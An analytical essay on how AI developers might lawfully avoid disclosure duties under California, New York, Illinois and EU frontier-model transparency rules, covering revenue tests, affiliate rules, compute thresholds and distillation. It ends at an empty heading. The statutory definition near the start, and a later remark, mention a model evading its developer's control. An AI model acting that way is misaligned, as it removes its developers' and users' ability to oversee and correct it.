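# Regulatory arbitrage under inconsistent frontier AI transparency rules

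## The disclosure rules and the gaps between them

Frontier AI transparency laws require companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models to publish or file information about how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to a public authority. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted such rules since 2024. The rules overlap heavily, but they differ in which developers they cover, which acts trigger duties, and who receives the resulting documents. A developer that dislikes its duties may therefore be able to change which ones apply to it.

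Regulatory arbitrage means lawfully arranging a business or product so that a lighter rule, or none, applies to essentially the same activity. The term comes from finance, where the usual example is a bank that moves loans into a separate vehicle with lower capital requirements while keeping most of the risk. An AI developer would do the equivalent by continuing to build and sell much the same model while disclosing less about it.

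### What counts as arbitrage

Evasion, unlike arbitrage, means breaking a rule that applies. A developer evades California's law if it trains a model above the compute threshold and releases it without the required report. If it instead stops training just short of the threshold, it can release a nearly identical model without a report and still comply with the law.

Ordinary business choices are harder to separate from arbitrage because they can produce the same facts. A company may train a smaller model only because it is cheaper to run, without ever considering the threshold. Whether this is arbitrage depends on the company's motive, which outsiders rarely know. If a company gives up on building frontier models altogether because of the law, it has been deterred and is not engaging in arbitrage, since it is no longer carrying on "in substance the same activity".

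Lobbying changes a rule for every firm, while arbitrage changes one firm's position under an existing rule. In July 2025, California's legislature amended its bill to require developers to retain a third-party evaluator, but it removed the requirement from the final text. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, treats the removal as a sign of how fragile such duties are when industry opposes them. As a result of the removal, every large developer in California discloses less than it otherwise would have, without having to rearrange its operations.

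A developer can also stay fully covered by the rules but write very little. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's bill sets no particular standards for the content of the disclosures. A developer that publishes a vague safety document is still under the same rule as everyone else, so such thin compliance falls outside the definition of regulatory arbitrage.

### Why the laws count computation

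All four regimes start from the amount of arithmetic that went into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one addition or multiplication. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip.) A common approximation puts the training total at six operations for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives:

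6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

The state laws cover a model only if it is a foundation model as well as meeting the compute threshold. The three states define a foundation model as one that its developer trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and made adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A very large model that only predicts the weather would not be covered. The EU uses the term "general-purpose AI model", and its definition also requires generality and competence across many tasks.

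Legislators chose compute as the threshold measure largely because developers know it early. Mishcon de Reya's page on *Recital 112* of the EU's AI Act explains that companies plan training runs and allocate computing resources well ahead, so they can tell before a run ends whether the model will exceed the threshold. California's statute similarly instructs the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to prefer tests that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify.

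Compute is an indirect measure of danger, which makes arbitrage possible because a developer may be able to reduce a model's training compute without reducing its capability. Lawmakers have acknowledged the measure's limits. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve and for supplementing it with capability benchmarks. California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

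### The four regimes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, listed in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

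SB 53 has two very different tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must include seven items: the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items covers safety testing. A frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

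Most of the safety information comes from the upper tier, the large frontier developers. These are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates (companies under common control with them), had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Their transparency reports must summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The main civil penalties also apply only to this tier.

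New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the amended law copies California's compute and revenue tests. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a disclosure statement in which a large frontier developer must name its owners, offices and points of contact. The law covers only models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. California's statute has no such geographic limit, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

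Illinois came third, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Whistleblower protections and a disclosure statement requirement much like New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and to hire an independent auditor every year follow on 1 January 2028. The definitions in the engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, match California's almost word for word.

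Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and describes them as a de facto national standard. This seems right for a company well above both thresholds, and it leaves such a company little to gain from exploiting differences between the three states. But because all three laws use the same two thresholds, a developer that gets below the compute threshold in California also gets below it in New York and Illinois.

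The EU's AI Act has a more heavily regulated tier for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models with high-impact capabilities, according to the European Commission's page on *Article 51*. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities above 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the states' figure, and there is no revenue test. A provider (the Act's word for a developer that supplies a model) can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, including the number of parameters and the quality or size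 of the data set.

Placing a model on the EU market triggers the EU's disclosure duties. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* stresses that the Act regulates only models placed on the market, and the definition that the Future of Life Institute reproduces excludes models in research, development or prototyping before that point. One duty can apply earlier, because a provider must notify the authorities within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold.

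Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, and must show compliance by other means, according to a July 2026 guide to the four regimes by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

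| Regime | Compute test | Revenue test | Triggering act | Main disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million with affiliates, for the heavier duties | Starting to train the model; its release, for the transparency report | Public framework and model reports; incident reports and internal-use summaries to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same, with a link to New York | As California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts |
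| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Same; activity in Illinois, for the disclosure statement | As California, plus a disclosure statement and, from 2028, an audit summary and redacted report |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption | None | Placing the model on the EU market | Notice of the model; under the Code, a framework, model reports and incident reports to the AI Office |

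The last column doesn't show that the disclosures go to different readers. The states require large developers to publish their frameworks and model reports online. Signatories of the EU Code send theirs to the AI Office, and need to publish summaries only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. When a developer escapes the rules, the information is therefore lost mostly to the public in California's case and to a regulator in the EU's.

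### An invented developer

Tarn is a hypothetical company that had $300 million in revenue last year. Its only model is the 500-billion-parameter system from the calculation above, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. Tarn sells access to it in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Paris.

In the EU, Tarn's model is at six times the compute threshold, so Tarn must notify the Commission, even if it plans to contest the presumption. Unless it rebuts the presumption, it must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. In the three states, Tarn has no obligations under the frontier laws, whatever its revenue, because its model was trained with 60% of the compute that would make it a frontier model. If sales doubled to $600 million next year and the model stayed the same, the state laws still would not apply.

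Tarn would enter the states' lower tier by adding a little more than 4 × 10^25 operations. The states count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts an existing model), so Tarn could reach the threshold with a heavy round of either, without training a new model from scratch. It would then have to provide the seven-item report and incident reports, but would not need a framework until the calendar year after its revenue passed $500 million.

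Tarn has not engaged in regulatory arbitrage so far. It is a mid-sized company that the states chose to exclude and the EU chose to cover. But if Tarn withdrew the model from Paris to escape the AI Act, its American customers would notice no change, and none of the four regimes would require any disclosure about the model.

Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted about fifteen models in Tarn's band, between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, in May 2026, and only three above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). All three came out in 2025, so the count very likely misses newer models without public estimates. Even so, it suggests that the choice of threshold changes how the rules treat a good number of real systems.

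### The routes, and what would show that someone used them

Each condition in these laws gives a developer something to adjust:

- It can keep its revenue under $500 million, or try to place the model in a company whose revenue the law does not combine with that of its backers.
- It can hold training compute under a threshold, for instance by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.
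- It can withhold a model from the EU market or release it there later.
- It can use a model only inside the company, so that no release triggers a public report.
- It can classify an incident as something short of the kind that it must report.
- It can move its offices, staff or training runs to a place with lighter rules.

A gap between the rules is not evidence that a developer has exploited it. A convincing case would have to show that the developer changed its behaviour at that gap, and that the rule explains the change better than cost, engineering, security or other law. Ruling out these other explanations is the hard part. If Tarn released its next model in the United States in March and in Europe in September, the delay would be consistent with avoiding the European rules, but Tarn might have lacked the chips to serve European customers or been waiting on a privacy regulator. The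 AI Act would become the better explanation if Tarn's models below 10^25 operations kept arriving in Europe on time while the larger ones did not, or if the delays began only when the Act's duties took effect.

For a numerical threshold, the best evidence of arbitrage would be bunching, an unusual cluster of cases just on the favourable side of the line. One model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would be very weak evidence, because its developer could have stopped there for other reasons. Many models just under 10^26, where there were none before the law, would be much harder to explain in other ways. Companies' own statements are also evidence, but less reliable, because a firm that blames a law for its decision may be trying to get the law changed.

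The record is also short. As of October 2026, SB 53 has been in force for nine months and the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for two. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, so any response to them so far would be anticipatory. Finding little avoidance now is therefore weak evidence that developers will not attempt it later.

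## The $500 million revenue test and corporate structure

A developer that has trained a frontier model can avoid most duties under California's SB 53 if its revenue, as the law counts it, was no more than $500 million in the previous year. The same is true in New York and Illinois, but not in the EU, which has no revenue test.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Under the definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company's revenue matters only if the company is already a frontier developer, meaning one that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model".

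The phrase "has trained" has no time limit, so a company that trained one frontier model in 2025 and has built only small ones since is still a frontier developer. "Initiated the training of" covers a company from the start of a training run. The definition also counts compute that the company "intends to use", so a lab cannot avoid coverage because its half-finished model has not yet reached 10^26 operations.

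The phrase "together with its affiliates" adds the revenue of any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controller. Control can be indirect, so a company still counts if it is connected to the developer through a chain of holding companies. The test uses gross revenue from any business in any country, which excludes money from investors.

SB 53 does not define "control." Federal securities rules define an affiliate in almost the same words, but they also define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, by contract or otherwise. A California court might well use that definition, but SB 53 does not require it to.

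"In the preceding calendar year" fixes a company's status by its last completed year, whatever it is earning now.

### What changes at the line

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a law firm's guide, concludes that the bulk of SB 53's obligations apply only to large frontier developers. The statute divides them as follows:

| Duty or sanction | Frontier developer at $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
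|---|---|---|
| Seven-item transparency report | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Public safety framework, which the developer must follow | No | Yes |
| Public summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Summaries to the state of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
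| Anonymous internal channel for staff concerns | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Some of the duties SB 53 places on smaller frontier developers are weaker because they carry no civil penalty. One is the duty to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Employees can still sue over retaliation. The Attorney General might also be able to use California's general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices, but nobody has tested this.

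### A year's delay

Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model and has revenue of $450 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027. The test for 2027 uses 2026 revenue, so the developer stays in the lower tier all year. If its 2027 revenue arrives evenly, it passes $500 million in the first week of February, but it can release models without publishing a framework or any risk assessment for almost eleven more months, until the heavier duties begin on 1 January 2028.

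An elevenfold rise in a year is fast but not implausible for this industry. Anthropic said in September 2025 that its annualized revenue had grown from about $1 billion at the start of that year to more than $5 billion by August.

A growing company gets this delay automatically. A lab could also delay deliberately near the end of a year. If it expects to earn $510 million, it could push $15 million of sales into January and gain twelve months in the lower tier. SB 53 does not define "gross revenues" either, which leaves some room to argue about when a prepaid subscription counts. The delay also applies when revenue falls, so a developer whose revenue drops from $600 million to $100 million keeps the heavier duties throughout the year of the drop.

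A takeover can end the delay early. If a company that had revenue of $10 billion in 2026 buys the lab in June 2027, the combined revenue of the lab and its affiliates for the preceding calendar year is far above $500 million. On the most natural reading, the lab becomes a large frontier developer on the day the purchase closes. By the same logic, a parent could move a lab into the lower tier just as quickly by giving up control of it.

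### Testing corporate structures against the affiliate rule

Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, has now trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and still earns $300 million a year. Holm, a hypothetical retailer with $40 billion in revenue, wants its own frontier model without the heavier duties.

Holm's simplest plan is to set up a subsidiary with no customers and have it train the model. This fails because Holm controls the subsidiary, so Holm's $40 billion counts toward the subsidiary's revenue under the test. Using a sister company under the same owner fails for the same reason. The duties fall on the company that trained the model rather than on Holm, but the public still gets the framework and the risk summaries.

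A joint venture is harder to classify. If Holm has 51% of the votes and appoints the board, the affiliate rule covers the venture. If Holm and a bank have 50% each, either can block a decision but neither can direct the venture alone. A court could find that they control it jointly or that nobody controls it. If five partners have 20% each, a court is more likely to find that nobody controls it. A venture with no sales would then be a small developer, however much its owners earn.

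Holm could also pay $5 billion for a fifth of Tarn, without a board majority or any right to direct its work. This would not push Tarn over the revenue threshold, because Holm's revenue counts only if Holm controls Tarn, and the $5 billion is capital, not revenue. Such stakes are common in the industry. Microsoft has one in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have them in Anthropic. Those stakes do not affect whether either lab meets the test, since each earns billions of dollars itself. A minority stake could still amount to control if the contracts that come with it let the investor decide what the lab trains or sells.

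If Holm hires a contractor to run the training, the contractor has trained the model, and Holm has arguably "initiated the training" by ordering it. Holm would then be a frontier developer itself, and its own revenue would put it in the upper tier even without the affiliate rule. Holm's status is less clear if it only says what it would like to buy and the contractor decides to build it.

Licensing a finished model looks like the widest gap. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay from the bill's last weeks in the legislature, argues that a company with more than $500 million in revenue can avoid the upper tier by licensing someone else's base model and customizing it. A reader objects in a comment that the statute counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. The essay's argument seems stronger, because a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the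 necessary compute, and a licensee did not use the compute in the original run.

The public usually loses little from such a licence, because the original developer is large and has published its documents. But if Holm licenses Tarn's model, neither company has to publish a framework, because Tarn's revenue is below $500 million and Holm hasn't trained a model. Licence fees would count toward Tarn's revenue, but Holm could keep them low and put most of its money into a minority stake in Tarn.

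Another weakness is that the affiliate rule adds up revenue but not compute. Suppose one Holm subsidiary trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and a sister company then applies 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The model has received 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has used that much. Holm's lawyers could argue that neither is a frontier developer. That argument would carry considerable risk, since SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a court could decide that the first subsidiary initiated the whole run.

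There is no public sign that any AI company has adopted one of these structures to stay under $500 million.

### Labs with capital but little revenue

Some companies may fall below the $500 million revenue threshold without any restructuring. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 but had nothing for sale, and said it would not release a product before a superintelligent system. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati started in early 2025, raised about $2 billion that July. Its first product was a service for fine-tuning other developers' open models.

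Neither company publishes its revenue or training compute, so outsiders cannot tell which tier it is in, or whether SB 53 covers it. Nothing suggests that either chose its business plan because of the law, and both had announced themselves months before the $500 million figure entered the bill. This is not arbitrage by the definition in the previous section, although the public would learn just as little about a frontier model either company trained.

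The lower tier may not have any members yet. The three models that CSIS counted above 10^26 operations in May 2026 came from OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, and xAI merged in March 2025 with the social network X, which has yearly revenue in the billions, according to press reports. A small developer could still have crossed the compute threshold without outsiders knowing.

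xAI's later history runs against the idea of structuring. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI in February 2026, which added billions of dollars of revenue to the sum. A group that wanted to minimize its duties would hardly do this. Keeping the companies apart would probably not have helped, however, because Musk controlled both of them and SB 53 treats companies under common control as affiliates. A founder who wants to separate a lab's revenue from that of his other businesses has to give up control of one or the other.

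A test based on spending would reach a rich lab with no sales. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), proposed regulating the company rather than the model, with annual spending on AI research or compute as a possible trigger. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's proposed federal framework would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. A lab that spent $1.2 billion a year on AI research and sold nothing would be covered by that framework but exempt from SB 53's heavier duties. Holm, whose $40 billion in revenue comes from shops, would be exempt from Anthropic's framework but subject to SB 53's heavier duties if it spent $600 million on a single frontier model and sold no AI. New York's original bill had a compute-cost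 test, but the state replaced it with California's revenue test.

### Why California chose $500 million

SB 53 originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase to $500 million among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill had been weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

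The higher figure mostly gives a growing company more time. If a developer's revenue triples every year, it takes about a year and a half to grow from $100 million to $500 million, plus the wait for the next calendar year.

Earlier versions of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The final version leaves this to the legislature, with annual advice from the Department of Technology. This change matters more for arbitrage because California will need a new statute to close the gap if a company finds a structure that the affiliate rule misses. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on implementing SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years.

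The case for sparing smaller firms is partly about cost and partly about competition. In its findings, the legislature calls for tracking the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the thresholds as an attempt to do both. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. *More on SB 53*, though generally critical of the bill, accepts the practical argument that expensive compliance can protect large incumbents from new rivals.

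These arguments would be stronger if revenue were the only test. But the revenue test applies only to companies that have started a training run of more than 10^26 operations. A company that can pay for such a run may have low revenue, but it isn't small in other ways, and it isn't behind the frontier in the sense the legislature seems to have meant in its findings.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the bill should focus on the model's risk rather than the developer's size. They quoted *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had advised the governor against general thresholds based on company size. The report warned that such thresholds could miss small developers of influential models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, while bringing in large companies from other industries that are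 only exploring AI.

DeepSeek is a poor example for the revenue test because its V3 model falls far below SB 53's compute threshold. V3 used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual approximation gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold. SB 53 would therefore not cover the model whatever DeepSeek's revenue. *More on SB 53* cites a count of around 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, but this is also less of a worry than it looks, because hardly any of them will ever train a frontier model.

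The objection does hold for a lab that trains above 10^26 operations and sells little. Revenue roughly indicates how many people use a model and how easily its developer can afford compliance staff, but it indicates almost nothing about whether the model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. A lab without customers can face both problems while its model is still on its own servers.

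### Ownership filings as a check

The affiliate rule works only if someone can find out who controls whom. California requires no ownership filing, and a developer that believes its revenue is below $500 million does not have to tell anyone. Most AI labs are private companies, so their revenue is usually known only from press reports or their own announcements.

The ownership disclosures that New York and Illinois will require from January 2027 should help a little. Illinois will require a new statement every year, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. An official could compare one year's filing with the next and see that a parent company had cut its stake in a lab from 60% to 45%. A filing could also point to a sister company that should have filed but did not.

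New York requires only large frontier developers to file, so a joint venture that nobody controls, or a lab with a rich minority investor, has no reason to submit the document that would let officials examine its structure. Requiring every frontier developer to file, and to include its revenue and main investors, would be a much better check and would place very little burden on a small lab.

### What companies did at an older threshold

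Companies sometimes stay small to avoid disclosure rules, as they have under American securities law. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor examine them. Larger companies had to comply for financial years ending from November 2004. Regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for most companies with a public float below $75 million, which did not have to begin even the management assessment until December 2007. Public float is the market value of the shares held by investors other than the company's affiliates.

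Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, tested whether this exemption gave companies a reason to stay small. They compared companies that could benefit from staying under $75 million with control companies that had no such incentive. The first group invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares in outside hands, released more bad news and reported lower earnings. Any one of these could have an ordinary explanation, but avoidance is a convincing explanation for the pattern because all of them push a company's float down.

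The comparison with AI has limits. A company can reduce its float without changing its business, by buying back shares or moving them to insiders, but a lab that holds down its revenue has to turn customers away. Avoiding compliance also saves a lab less relative to its business. If compliance cost $1 million a year in both cases, it would equal 1.3% of a $75 million float but only 0.2% of $500 million in revenue. Labs also tend to grow too fast to stay near the threshold for long. A lab whose revenue triples every year goes from $400 million to $500 million in under eleven weeks.

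Changes in ownership are the closer parallel. Sarbanes-Oxley didn't count shares held by affiliates, so a company could get under the limit by moving shares to them. SB 53 does count affiliates' revenue, so a lab would have to separate from its affiliates to get under the limit, for example by having a parent reduce its stake until it no longer has control. Gao and her co-authors could detect avoidance because they had many companies and compulsory filings to study. There are only a handful of frontier developers, most of them private, so the evidence would have to come from the history and terms of individual deals.

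## Staying under the training-compute thresholds

The revenue test affects only how many duties a frontier developer has. A developer that stays below the compute thresholds avoids the state laws altogether and, in the EU, the presumption of systemic risk. Several common engineering techniques produce a more capable model for the same training compute, and the laws count some of them but not others.

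### Working out a model's training compute

The usual approximation of training compute is six operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The learning step that follows takes roughly twice as many, or four.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token. Engineers call these the active parameters, and only they belong in the formula. For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens, it gives:

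6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

Like Tarn's original model, this one is above the EU threshold and below the states'. If it had a trillion total parameters and an outsider used that number by mistake, they would estimate 3 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that it was a frontier model.

Now suppose the developer spends another 4.5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The total rises to 1.05 × 10^26. SB 53's definition, as reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, counts the original run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so the developer has now trained a frontier model.

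The statute is less clear about which reinforcement learning operations count toward the threshold. The model first generates attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on them takes another six. If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the 4.5 × 10^25 operations. Without that quarter, the total would be about 9.4 × 10^25, below the threshold. The natural reading of the statute counts generation, since the attempts are used only for training, but the text is not explicit.

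### Fine-tuning an existing model

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) analysed four techniques that could keep a capable model below a compute threshold. They examined the EU AI Act and Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Their technical estimates are still useful, although they come mostly from small-model experiments that were not designed to measure compute savings. The legal questions need new answers under the state laws. Because New York and Illinois share California's definition of a frontier model, the conclusions about SB 53 below should hold in all three states.

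If a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations counted only the original training run, a developer could train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, fine-tune it with another 5 × 10^25, and remain outside the law. Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether the second amount counted. SB 53 counts it, as does Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, which includes all computation intended to improve a model before deployment.

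Pistillo and Villalobos would not count all fine-tuning. Most of it uses less than 1% of the original compute and merely adapts a model to a particular job. They therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training that would measurably improve a model in general. They used a scaling law in which test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15. They judged a 2% fall to be the smallest that stands out from random variation. To achieve it, compute has to grow by a factor of:

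0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. They propose counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original compute, whether in one round or over several.

Such a rule would exempt ordinary customization, but it would open a small gap that SB 53 doesn't have. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tune it with another 1.3 × 10^25. The total would exceed 10^26, but the fine-tuning wouldn't count toward the threshold. The calculation also assumes that further training helps about as much per operation as the original training did. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an exception, in which a different training method drastically improved performance on particular tasks using only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

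SB 53 also has a gap when training is split between companies. The previous section showed this with two sister companies, but unrelated companies can fall into the same gap without coordinating. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company downloads it and trains it with another 5 × 10^25. The total of 1.3 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model, but neither company "has used" more than 10^26 operations.

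Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks by contrast that the statute probably requires a company that fine-tunes an open model to count the original developer's compute toward its own total. This worries him because Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models, could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. Airbnb might not be able to calculate the total, since Alibaba did not disclose Qwen's training compute. But if the original compute doesn't count, Curl warns, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could offer models near the frontier with little oversight. He suggests counting all the compute but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would be a sensible rule, but the words "has used" make it hard to read the current statute that way.

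The EU has a more definite answer. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the example above, the second company used 62.5%, so it would take on a provider's duties. The one-third threshold is fairly high, since a modification just below it would reduce test loss by about 4% under Pistillo and Villalobos's formula, twice the smallest change they consider detectable.

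### Distillation and New York's deleted clause

Distillation is harder to cover with a compute threshold because the new, smaller model (the student) benefits from training already done on a larger one (the teacher). Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two reinforcement learning methods. In kickstarting, a trained agent guides a new one, which may eventually surpass it. In reincarnation, developers reuse earlier agents instead of training a new one from scratch.

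They estimate that these methods can reduce compute by up to about ten times. In one experiment, kickstarted agents needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch. Reincarnation reduced compute by 10 to 15 times when the aim was to match the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 times when the aim was to surpass it.

For language models, the tenfold figure looks optimistic. One of the paper's examples is Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, but this doesn't show that Orca was as capable as those models. The paper also makes a better comparison, between distilled models and ordinary ones with the same performance, in which the best distilled models needed 60% less compute. That 2.5-fold reduction is still enough to matter, because a model that would ordinarily take 2 × 10^26 operations could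 be trained with 8 × 10^25.

SB 53 does not appear to count the compute used to train a teacher model towards the total for a student distilled from it. Its cumulative rule covers changes that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", and a student with its own newly trained parameters is not a changed version of its teacher. Curl warns that a developer could therefore train a large teacher and distil it into a student that has frontier capabilities but falls outside the statute.

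How much the public loses depends on who owns the teacher. Suppose a large lab trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations, distils it into a student with 3 × 10^25, and releases only the student. The lab became a frontier developer when it started training the teacher, so it still has to publish a safety framework and send the state its summaries of the risks from internal use. But it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on the student, which is the model people will use. It also doesn't have to report safety incidents involving the student because, as Gluck notes, SB 53 only encourages such reports for models below the threshold. If an unrelated company with no frontier model of its own trained the student on answers bought from the lab, that company would have no duties under SB 53.

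The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this. According to Gluck's comparison, the bill also counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the compute cost exceeded $5 million. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10^26-operation run at around $100 million. At that price, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations, so the clause would have covered distilled models at about a twentieth of the main compute threshold.

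The distillation clause would mainly have covered large labs that distilled their own models, because New York's duties applied only to large developers. The 2025 bill defined these as companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A company that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model, and had trained no other frontier model, would have been exempt.

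New York removed its provision on distilled models in March 2026, when it adopted California's wording, as Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation. Illinois also follows California, so none of the three state laws now covers a student model on the basis of its teacher's training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two fixes. The first is to cover every student model whose teacher exceeds the threshold. This resembles New York's clause without the $5 million floor, so it could apply even to a tiny model built to run on a phone. The second is to divide the threshold by the compute that distillation saves. A tenfold saving would lower the American threshold for distilled models to 10^25 operations, while a 2.5-fold saving would lower it to 4 × 10^25. Either fix would need a definition of distillation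 that excludes models whose developers merely collected some AI-written text from the web.

Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the AI Act does not address model reuse either. This seems slightly too pessimistic, because Recital 111 counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, and a teacher's outputs are synthetic data. Suppose a developer trains a student with 50 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 operations. The developer used a teacher with 500 billion active parameters to write 2 trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter for each:

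2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 operations

The total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. If the teacher had generated only half a trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.5 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply. The EU counts the compute used to run the teacher but not the compute used to train it, which could easily be a hundred times larger.

### Growing a small model into a larger one

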